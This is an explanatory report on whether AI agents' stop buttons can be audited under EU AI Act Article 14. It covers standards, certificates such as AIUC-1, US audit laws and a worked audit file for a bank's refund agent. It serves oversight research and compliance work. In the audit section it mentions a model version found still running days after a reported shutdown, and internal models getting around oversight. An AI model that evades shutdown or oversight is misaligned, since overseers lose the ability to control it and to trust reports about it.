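A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may have a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Or it may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that Annex III covers only certain uses in these areas, so an AI system in a personnel department isn't automatically high-risk.

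The table applies these rules to some examples. The results it gives are likely outcomes rather than legal findings, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

| Agent | Does Article 14 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is in Annex III |
| Decides whether a customer may have a loan | Yes | Credit assessment is in Annex III |
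| Issues refunds | Probably not | Refunds are not a listed use |
| Frees disk space on a server | Probably not | General office work is not a listed use |
| Halts an infusion pump when the dose is dangerous | Probably | It protects health within a medical device |
| Orders supplies for the same pump | Probably not | It makes a service more efficient and has no safety function |

The last two rows depend on a recent change to the meaning of "safety component", a category that can make an AI system inside a product high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits the term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, automate work or improve efficiency don't count. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some influence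 over whether its own product needs a stop.

A general office agent is harder to classify, because its owner can use it for almost anything. If its maker advertises it for email and spreadsheets, ranking applicants isn't its intended purpose, but a personnel manager might use it for that anyway. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European standards committee CEN, notes that a deployer can count as a provider in certain circumstances. Giving a general agent a high-risk use is probably one of them. The employer would then have to meet Article 14 itself, for an agent that it didn't build and may not be able to change.

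The same draft's definition of harm helps explain why the refund agent falls outside. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those. An agent that paid millions to the wrong customers would be a disaster for the bank but would cause little harm in this sense. The bank still needs a way to stop the agent, but it can't rely on the AI Act to make a supplier provide one.

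### The new dates

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same two dates. Guides written before July 2026 usually have the old dates.

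Legislators said they changed the Act mainly because the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The late standards matter most for the stop button, because without the change providers would have had to meet Article 14 before anyone had agreed what a good stop looks like. Until December 2027, though, a supplier can sell an agent that ranks job applicants even if the agent doesn't meet Article 14. An employer that wants a stop before then has to ask for it in the contract.

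### Assessing an agent that ranks job applicants

For example, a supplier sells such an agent to a chain of shops. The agent reads applications, ranks them, emails rejections to the lowest-ranked candidates and books interviews for the others. The supplier is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

1. The supplier classifies the agent. Selecting job applicants is a listed use, so the agent is high-risk.

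2. It works out what could go wrong and which oversight measures would help. One risk is that the agent marks down everyone with a gap in their career. If it sends 20 rejections a minute and a recruiter takes ten minutes to notice, 200 people have already had an email. A stop prevents the next rejection, but those 200 need a reversal under point (d), so the agent has to keep a list of them.

3. It chooses a safe state. A sensible one would be that no further email or booking goes out, every application is still in the system, and the unfinished ranking is clearly marked as unfinished. Otherwise a recruiter might take the half-made list for the final one and never look at the people missing from it.

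4. It writes the technical documentation, the file that shows how the system meets the Act. On this subject the file has to cover the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for. The Omnibus has simplified the documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies.

5. It writes instructions for the shops, which should explain how to stop the agent, what the stop leaves unfinished and which measures the shops have to provide themselves.

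6. It assesses the agent against the requirements and declares that the agent conforms.

The provider does the last step, the conformity assessment, itself. The Act's definition of a substantial modification, which CEN reproduces, refers to "the initial conformity assessment carried out by the provider". For employment systems, the usual reading of Article 43 is that the provider follows the internal-control procedure in Annex VI, without any outside body. On that reading, nobody outside the company has to test the stop button before the agent goes on sale. The Omnibus amended the Act, so a provider should check this route in the current text.

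This gives suppliers a lot of freedom in what they write in the file. One might write, "The recruiter can stop the agent at any time using the Stop button." Another might write that no email or booking leaves the system more than ten seconds after the command, and attach the records of 299 test stops without a failure. Article 14 doesn't clearly require the second version. Both suppliers could declare that their agents conform, and the shops would see little difference unless they asked for the test records.

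The assessment must also be repeated after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. An update that made the agent ignore its stop button would presumably qualify, but the provider would discover the fault only by testing the button again.

### Biometric systems

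Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An auditor can check this prior approval far more easily than a "safe state", because she can pick a match from the records and look for the names of the two people who confirmed it.

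Biometric systems may also need to be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. This depends partly on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. For the applicant-ranking agent, the Act requires no such outside check and relies on the supplier's own judgement. An outside check makes sense for biometric systems because a wrong match can put an innocent person in a police cell, but an agent that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants can also do serious harm.

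### What a harmonised standard gives the provider

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards in ten areas, including human oversight (the subject of Article 14), logging, risk management and cybersecurity. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

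The presumption favours the provider, but it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to those requirements. If the standard on human oversight did not cover stopping, following it would give no presumption on point (e). An authority can still show that a particular system does not comply. Using the standard is voluntary, so a provider may prove conformity in another way, though that usually takes more work.

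A vague standard could therefore let a supplier get the presumption of conformity for a stop button that nobody had tested. A demanding one would require suppliers to measure how well their stop buttons work.

### The draft on human oversight

The standard's number has changed. VDE wrote in February 2026 that EN 18229-1 would cover human oversight. CEN has since divided the work into three parts: prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft) now covers only logging, prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, and prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight.

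The logging part would help an auditor check whether a stop worked. It requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Events include "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur", so a stop command that had no effect would count. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

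The German standards body DIN published the human oversight part later, on 7 August 2026, as its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public enquiry until 7 October. DIN sells the full text, but the contents list is free and shows which subjects the drafters considered. Several of them go well beyond the wording of Article 14.

| Heading in prEN 18229-3 | Why it matters for a stop | What an auditor would need from the clause |
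|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | A person may have only seconds to act | A duty to write down a time limit and test it |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Some systems act too fast for anyone to stop them | A rule on what has to replace the person |
| Overload and conflict | One person may have too many alerts | A limit on how much she has to watch |
| Alert-triggered intervention measures | Most people step in only after a warning | A maximum time from the fault to the alert |
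| Testing for automation bias | An overseer may accept whatever the system proposes | A test method and a pass mark |
| Safe state transition | This is the closest match to point (e) | A definition of the safe state, a time limit and a list of what must halt |
| Technical documentation | An assessor starts with the provider's file | A duty to include test results |

The draft addresses the problem of speed under the heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention." This describes the refund agent at full speed, when two seconds remained for a decision. Another heading covers the limits of leaving oversight to the deployer, which could stop suppliers from passing a weak design on to their customers.

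It is less clear whether the draft sets measurable criteria for a stop. The contents list has a heading on testing for automation bias but none on restarting or on testing the stop. The clauses on override, reversal and the safe state all begin on page 23, and the next subject begins on page 24, so the safe-state clause is at most about a page long. The draft is unlikely to set a single stopping time for every system, since the standard has to work for both hiring tools and medical devices. "Reaction timeframe" comes straight after the identification of risk scenarios, which suggests that each provider would derive its own time limit from the harm it expects.

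Critics of the draft may also have to wait for improvements. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted a faster procedure for AI standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The procedure is meant to be exceptional and temporary, and it is understandable given how late the standards are. But if the enquiry on a draft is positive and the bodies skip the formal vote, they deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-3 takes this route, a comment asking for a test of the stop would come too late for the first edition, on which providers will probably build their first compliant products.

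In the meantime, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Providers can use it for ideas, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

### AI in machines

The Omnibus has largely taken machines out of the direct reach of the AI Act, including Article 14, even though an agent that controls a robot arm or a warehouse vehicle can injure somebody. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B of Annex I because applying both laws together might have led to overlaps. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, describes the practical effect as excluding the AI Act's technical obligations for machinery.

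Anyone who buys a machine with a learning component should therefore look for the stop requirement in the machinery rules first. The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, well before the AI Act's high-risk rules are due to apply. Machine builders also have an advantage, because ISO 13850 already describes an emergency stop that an inspector can test.

Even with the change, an emergency stop on a robot arm ends the arm's movement, but an agent that plans the work of the whole warehouse may go on sending orders to other machines. The buyer should make sure that one of the two stops also halts the planning.

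### Is Article 14 too vague to audit?

Point (e) gives an auditor few criteria to apply. She can fail a system that has no stop of any kind, but if there is a button, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same applicant-ranking agent complies without either making a mistake.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) develops this objection for human oversight as a whole. According to the paper, compliance tests will probably fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments on whether the oversight works in a particular setting. One item on such a checklist might be that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An auditor can tick that item after looking at a training record, but the record doesn't show that the recruiter would notice a bad ranking. Only an experiment with real recruiters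 and planted errors could show that. Experiments cost much more, and their results may not apply to another employer.

The usual reply is that EU product laws are meant to set general aims and leave the figures and test methods to standards, which experts can revise without new legislation. Machine safety has long worked this way, and people don't generally expect a statute to specify how a stop button resets. The reply is good in principle, and stopping is probably the easiest part of Article 14 to standardise, because records can show whether an email was sent after the stop command. It is harder to test whether a recruiter relies too much on a ranking, since that depends on the recruiter's psychology.

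Whether compliance with the stop-button rule can be audited depends on a standard that is still in draft. Following the draft gives no presumption of conformity, and its headings cover the right subjects but don't show whether it will include a test of the stop button. Anyone who audits an agent against Article 14 today has to use their own criteria, which the provider can dispute.

The final standard could meet the objection without setting any figures itself, by requiring each provider to specify a time limit, a safe state and the parts of the system that must halt, then test them and record the results in the technical file. An auditor could check the agent against the provider's specifications and assess whether they suit the harm at stake. If the standard only requires providers to "consider" reaction time and the safe state, the objection will still hold after publication, and the presumption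 of conformity will make a weak stop function harder to challenge.

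## What certificates and audits of AI agents can show

Under the EU's AI Act, most suppliers assess their own stop buttons, so a buyer may also want an outside assessment. The supplier of the bank's refund agent could offer several. Most would show that the supplier has procedures for security or for managing AI, and follows them. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, also involves tests of the agent itself, but the tests its auditors describe are mostly attempts to make the agent misbehave, not to halt it. None of the supplier's certificates would cover how the bank's own employees respond to alerts, including those that arrive at night.

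### Assessments of a company's security

The supplier might first show the bank a consultant's report that it meets the CSF. NIST doesn't run such assessments, so the consultant and the supplier chose the method and the pass mark. The consultant may have given a good result for containment (RS.MI-01) after only reading the incident plan, so the bank has to look at the method.

A supplier that advertises "CSF certification" may not mean NIST's framework, because HITRUST, a private certification organisation, calls its own framework the HITRUST CSF. HITRUST has drafted a requirement on people's ability to intervene in an AI system. Its instructions tell the assessor to examine the organisation's policies and look for evidence that the organisation has reviewed, tested or audited its own controls. An assessor could probably do all that without seeing an agent stop.

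US federal agencies have a more formal process. Before an agency runs a system, an assessor must check the system's SP 800-53 controls, and a senior official must then accept its risks. The agency decides how often to repeat the assessment. The assessor can test a software stop only if the agency has added one to those controls.

SOC 2 reports are more common in business. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria for areas such as security and availability, then gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

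Even a Type 2 report may cover only the design of the supplier's control for stopping agents. The accountant usually tests a control by sampling occasions when somebody used it, and the supplier may not have stopped any agents during the period. Regular drills would give her something to examine, so the bank should ask whether the supplier holds them.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then evaluates how well it operates. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for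 the certifiers.

If the supplier has a procedure for testing the stop before every release, the certifier can pick a few releases and look for the test records. This is useful because a supplier that always tests the stop is more likely to notice when an update breaks it. But the procedure might only require staff to press the button once while the agent is idle. Staff could follow it every time and keep complete records, and the stop could still fail under load.

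The organisation also has to establish its role, such as provider or user, for each AI system in scope. A certificate that a supplier holds as a provider therefore doesn't cover what the bank does as a user.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 for single agents. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against it, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. For AIUC-1, an accredited auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent has to withstand thousands of adversarial prompts designed to trick it into misbehaving. Sensiba sells these audits, so its praise for them is weak evidence, but the difference it describes is real. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar combination of adversarial testing and an audit of operational controls. Fin,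 a vendor of customer-service agents, says on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that the AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months.

An agent could refuse every one of those prompts and still send the refunds in its queue after somebody stops it. AIUC comes close to this case in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its comments on guidance that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, is preparing for banks. AIUC's illustration is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Its evidence would include:

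- the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use;
- limits on the rate or value of transactions;
- records of the agent's tool calls;
- a test that attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data, and decisions outside the agent's scope.

Human approval for sensitive actions appears only as a supplemental control, which the company may choose not to select. The illustration has no step for a person to interrupt the agent. It covers preventing a wrong refund, but a bank would also want to know what happens when prevention fails.

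Elsewhere in the same response, AIUC does recommend that the guidance expect staff to be able to pause, constrain or revoke an agent, or move it to a safe state, and that someone test whether this works. This is a proposal to the Financial Stability Board, so an AIUC-1 certificate is not evidence that anyone has run such a test, and the bank should ask for the test record.

AIUC's independence is a weak point. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, while the vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also assesses applicants' gaps against the standard beforehand and helps close them. The tests may be sound, but AIUC has an interest in applicants passing them. ISO certifiers usually answer to a separate accreditation body.

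### Audits of the largest developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. The requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. It won't apply to the bank, or to a supplier that builds its refund agent on another company's model.

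Laws in California and New York mostly have developers assess and disclose their own handling of risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit in that bill as a significant new step from transparency to verification. How far the audit verifies that a human can stop an AI agent depends largely on the developer.

Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Every year, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The section on audits does not require developers to have a stop mechanism or to operate one. Two of the framework's ten subjects are closely related: responding to critical safety incidents,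 and managing the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

If a developer wrote in its framework that staff can halt every internal agent within five minutes, the auditor would have to consider whether that was true. If the developer promised only "appropriate measures", the auditor would have very little to check. The law therefore gives developers some incentive to be vague, although people can criticize a vague framework once it is published.

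An audit is also more reliable if the auditor watches staff stop the agent instead of reading a report that they did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found a version of its model still active six days after staff had reported a full shutdown, so an auditor who relied on that report would have been wrong. The Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, which doesn't clearly include a live demonstration. Developers may insist on review at their own premises and restrict note-taking. But the auditor has to describe her method in the report, and the developer has to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so outsiders may learn whether she ran any tests.

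The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, however. A substantially modified model requires a new transparency report but no new audit, so a developer could release and replace several versions between audits.

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes duties for auditors, such as signing a statement that the audit followed the law, but no duty for any company to undergo an audit.

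The bill's rules on auditor independence became looser as it progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also includes a general rule against conflicts of interest. Licensed accountants, who write SOC 2 reports, can be exempted from some of the requirements because a state board already regulates them.

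CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, called 2027 "the year of the AI audit" in comments to MLex (2026) and said she expects more audit rules from other states.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended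 ways, so they again concern prevention more than stopping a model.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves". That is slightly harsh because an outside auditor is involved, but each company can choose its auditor and decide what its controls are supposed to do. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

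All these audits concern developers. AIUC points out that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is under control.

### How the assessments compare

| Assessment | What it covers | Who does it | How often | Must anyone operate the stop? | Does a model update end its validity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private CSF assessment | The outcomes the client selects | Any firm | As agreed | Only if the client asks for it | Only if the report sets that limit |
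| Federal authorisation | One system's SP 800-53 controls | Assessors, then a senior official | The agency decides | Only if the agency adds a stop and a test of it | No, but the agency has to analyse the change |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | A company's controls over a past period | Accounting firm | Usually every year | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body | Every year, with a new certificate after three | No | No |
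| AIUC-1 | One agent and its controls | Accredited auditor, with tests by AIUC | Every year, with tests at least every three months | Unclear, so ask for the test record | Apparently not, but the next test is at most three months away |
| Illinois audit | A developer's compliance with the law and its own framework | Independent third party | Every year from 2028 | No | No, but a major change needs a transparency report |
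| California registry | The auditors themselves | State agency | Registration from 2029 | No | Does not apply |
| White House accord | Whether a developer's controls work as intended | External auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the assessments in the table clearly requires one person to use the stop control and another to check what happened. A buyer who wants that has to arrange it separately, either as a test in the contract or as an extra task for an auditor who is already coming.

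The table also mixes different kinds of evidence. An audit against a management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, can show that the supplier has a procedure for testing the agent's stop function and follows it. A product test can show, for example, that version 4.2 of the agent halted within ten seconds with a full queue and four sub-agents, but it gives no evidence about version 4.3.

These two kinds of evidence are more useful together, because a product test goes out of date with the next update and a good management system makes somebody repeat the test. If the bank had to choose, it should take the product test, because it can require retesting in the contract but can't infer from a procedure that an agent halts.

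Neither a certificate nor an audit shows that the employee on duty will act. She works for the bank, so an audit of the supplier doesn't cover her. An audit of the bank could confirm that she is trained and on the rota, but she might still read the alert, decide that it looks like a product recall, and go back to sleep.

### Do certificates give false assurance?

Buyers easily assume that a certificate covers more than the assessor established, so Green's warning about a false sense of security applies. A board that sees "certified" on a supplier's website may assume that the agent will stop when told to. It may then approve the agent for larger sums and drop the test it had planned, even though the certificate didn't cover stopping.

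The US retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. That November, attackers began copying card numbers from its tills, eventually taking about 40 million. Staff of a US Senate committee later concluded that Target appeared not to have responded to several automated warnings from its detection software. A certificate that an AI agent can be stopped would likewise not show whether people would act on a warning and stop it.

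One case can't show how often certificates mislead. Comparing the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies wouldn't settle the question either. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certificates look more effective than they are, but companies with more to steal may be required to get one, which would have the opposite effect.

In most of these schemes, the company under assessment also chooses and pays the assessor, so an auditor known for failing clients may lose them. Registering auditors doesn't remove that pressure. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and breed distrust, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. Businesses that might face audits have their own reasons to oppose such a bill, but the objection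 is valid for stop controls, since two registered auditors could apply completely different tests to the same stop button.

Auditors could adopt three practices now to reduce the risk of false assurance. Unannounced drills are the best remedy for what went wrong at Target, because they test people as well as software. The auditor should pick the date, because the payments manager may choose a quiet afternoon when her most experienced colleague is on duty.

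Surveillance audits catch a stop function that has failed since the last visit, when they are frequent enough. If the supplier changes its model every six weeks, eight or nine versions pass between yearly visits and about two between quarterly tests. In its guidance for companies that build AI applications, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes.

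AIUC has a usefully long list of changes that should prompt a reassessment. It includes those for which the bank already plans to retest, such as a new model or tool, as well as changes to prompts, the agent's memory, the monitoring, the hosting and the number of customers. AIUC prefers a partial reassessment where the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. That seems right, since a bank that had to repeat 299 test stops every time it reworded an email would soon stop reporting changes.

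Stating the limits of a certificate's validity is the easiest of these measures to carry out. A statement such as "Halted within ten seconds in 299 tests of version 4.2; not valid for later versions" is much harder to misread than a logo. But it is also worse advertising, which is part of why suppliers buy certificates, so buyers will probably have to insist on it.

With these additions, an assessment can give good evidence about the override mechanism. Its evidence about the person who operates it is weaker, because the bank can't test that person nearly as often. If a certificate lacks these additions, the bank has reason to ask the supplier for its test log and still run its own tests.

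### An example audit file for one stop

The bank could collect the evidence for its own agent in one file and have an outsider review it. AIUC's suggested evidence package for high-risk uses is a reasonable model. The table adapts it to the stop on the refund agent, using invented details.

| Document | What the file contains | Findings that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The seven-part stop requirement, with its date and the name of the manager who approved it | It has no time limit, or the bank wrote it after the tests |
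| Design record | Every layer the stop has to reach, every tool and account the agent uses, and the separate clean-up program | The agent uses a tool or account that the record omits |
| Test log | All 299 runs from 2 to 9 November, with versions, conditions, times and end states, and the reason for each invalid run | A refund request left after the limit, a refund is missing at the end, or a run has disappeared from the sequence |
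| Drill results | Twelve surprise drills, with the person on duty, the time from alert to stop, and an account of anything that went wrong | The employee knew the date, or nobody followed up a missed stop |
| Staffing record | Who was on call for every hour the agent ran, with each person's training and permissions | An hour has nobody on call, or somebody on call had no permission to issue the stop |
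| Change log | Every change to the model, orchestrating program, tools, permissions and rate limit, with the decision on retesting | A change has neither a retest nor a reason for omitting one |

The evidence in the test log should come from systems other than the agent. AIUC recommends recording what an agent did, such as its tool calls, the permissions it used, the approvals it received and the results. AIUC would treat a model's account of its reasoning as an unverified explanation.

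The reviewer also needs to be independent of the people who run the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing companies that use AI ask auditors to confirm that those who manage the AI systems don't influence or control the assessment. At the bank, the payments manager can supply the file, but she shouldn't choose which parts of it the reviewer samples.

The reviewer first picks 20 of the 299 runs at random and compares the times in the log with the payment service's records. She then asks the employee on duty to stop a test copy of the agent while she watches. This extra run adds almost nothing to the statistics, but it shows whether people really use the procedure in the log.

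Next she compares the documents with each other, since each can look complete on its own. The staffing record shows that six people take turns on call, but the drill results list only four names. The other two, who work mainly at weekends, have therefore never stopped the agent in a drill. In one of the 12 drills, the employee missed the alert because her phone had silenced it. The bank has since changed the phone settings and repeated the drill, so this doesn't count as a failure under the table's criteria. But 11 successes in 12 drills support a reliability of only about 66 per cent, and the report should give that figure next to the 99 per cent for the mechanism.

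The change log contains a more serious problem. On 20 November, eleven days after the last test, the bank gave the agent a tool for sending gift cards to customers whose refunds were late. The design record doesn't mention the tool, and none of the 299 runs used it. When the reviewer has the employee stop a test copy that is sending gift cards, it stops issuing refunds within four seconds but keeps sending gift cards.

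The stop fails, even though the test log is accurate and every run in it was clean. AIUC suggests that such a record list the system's status (for example approved, restricted or suspended), the open findings and the person responsible. The reviewer marks the refund agent "restricted". The bank removes the gift-card tool that afternoon, adds it to the design record and the stop, and repeats the tests with the tool in use before turning it back on. It also schedules the two weekend employees first for the next drills.
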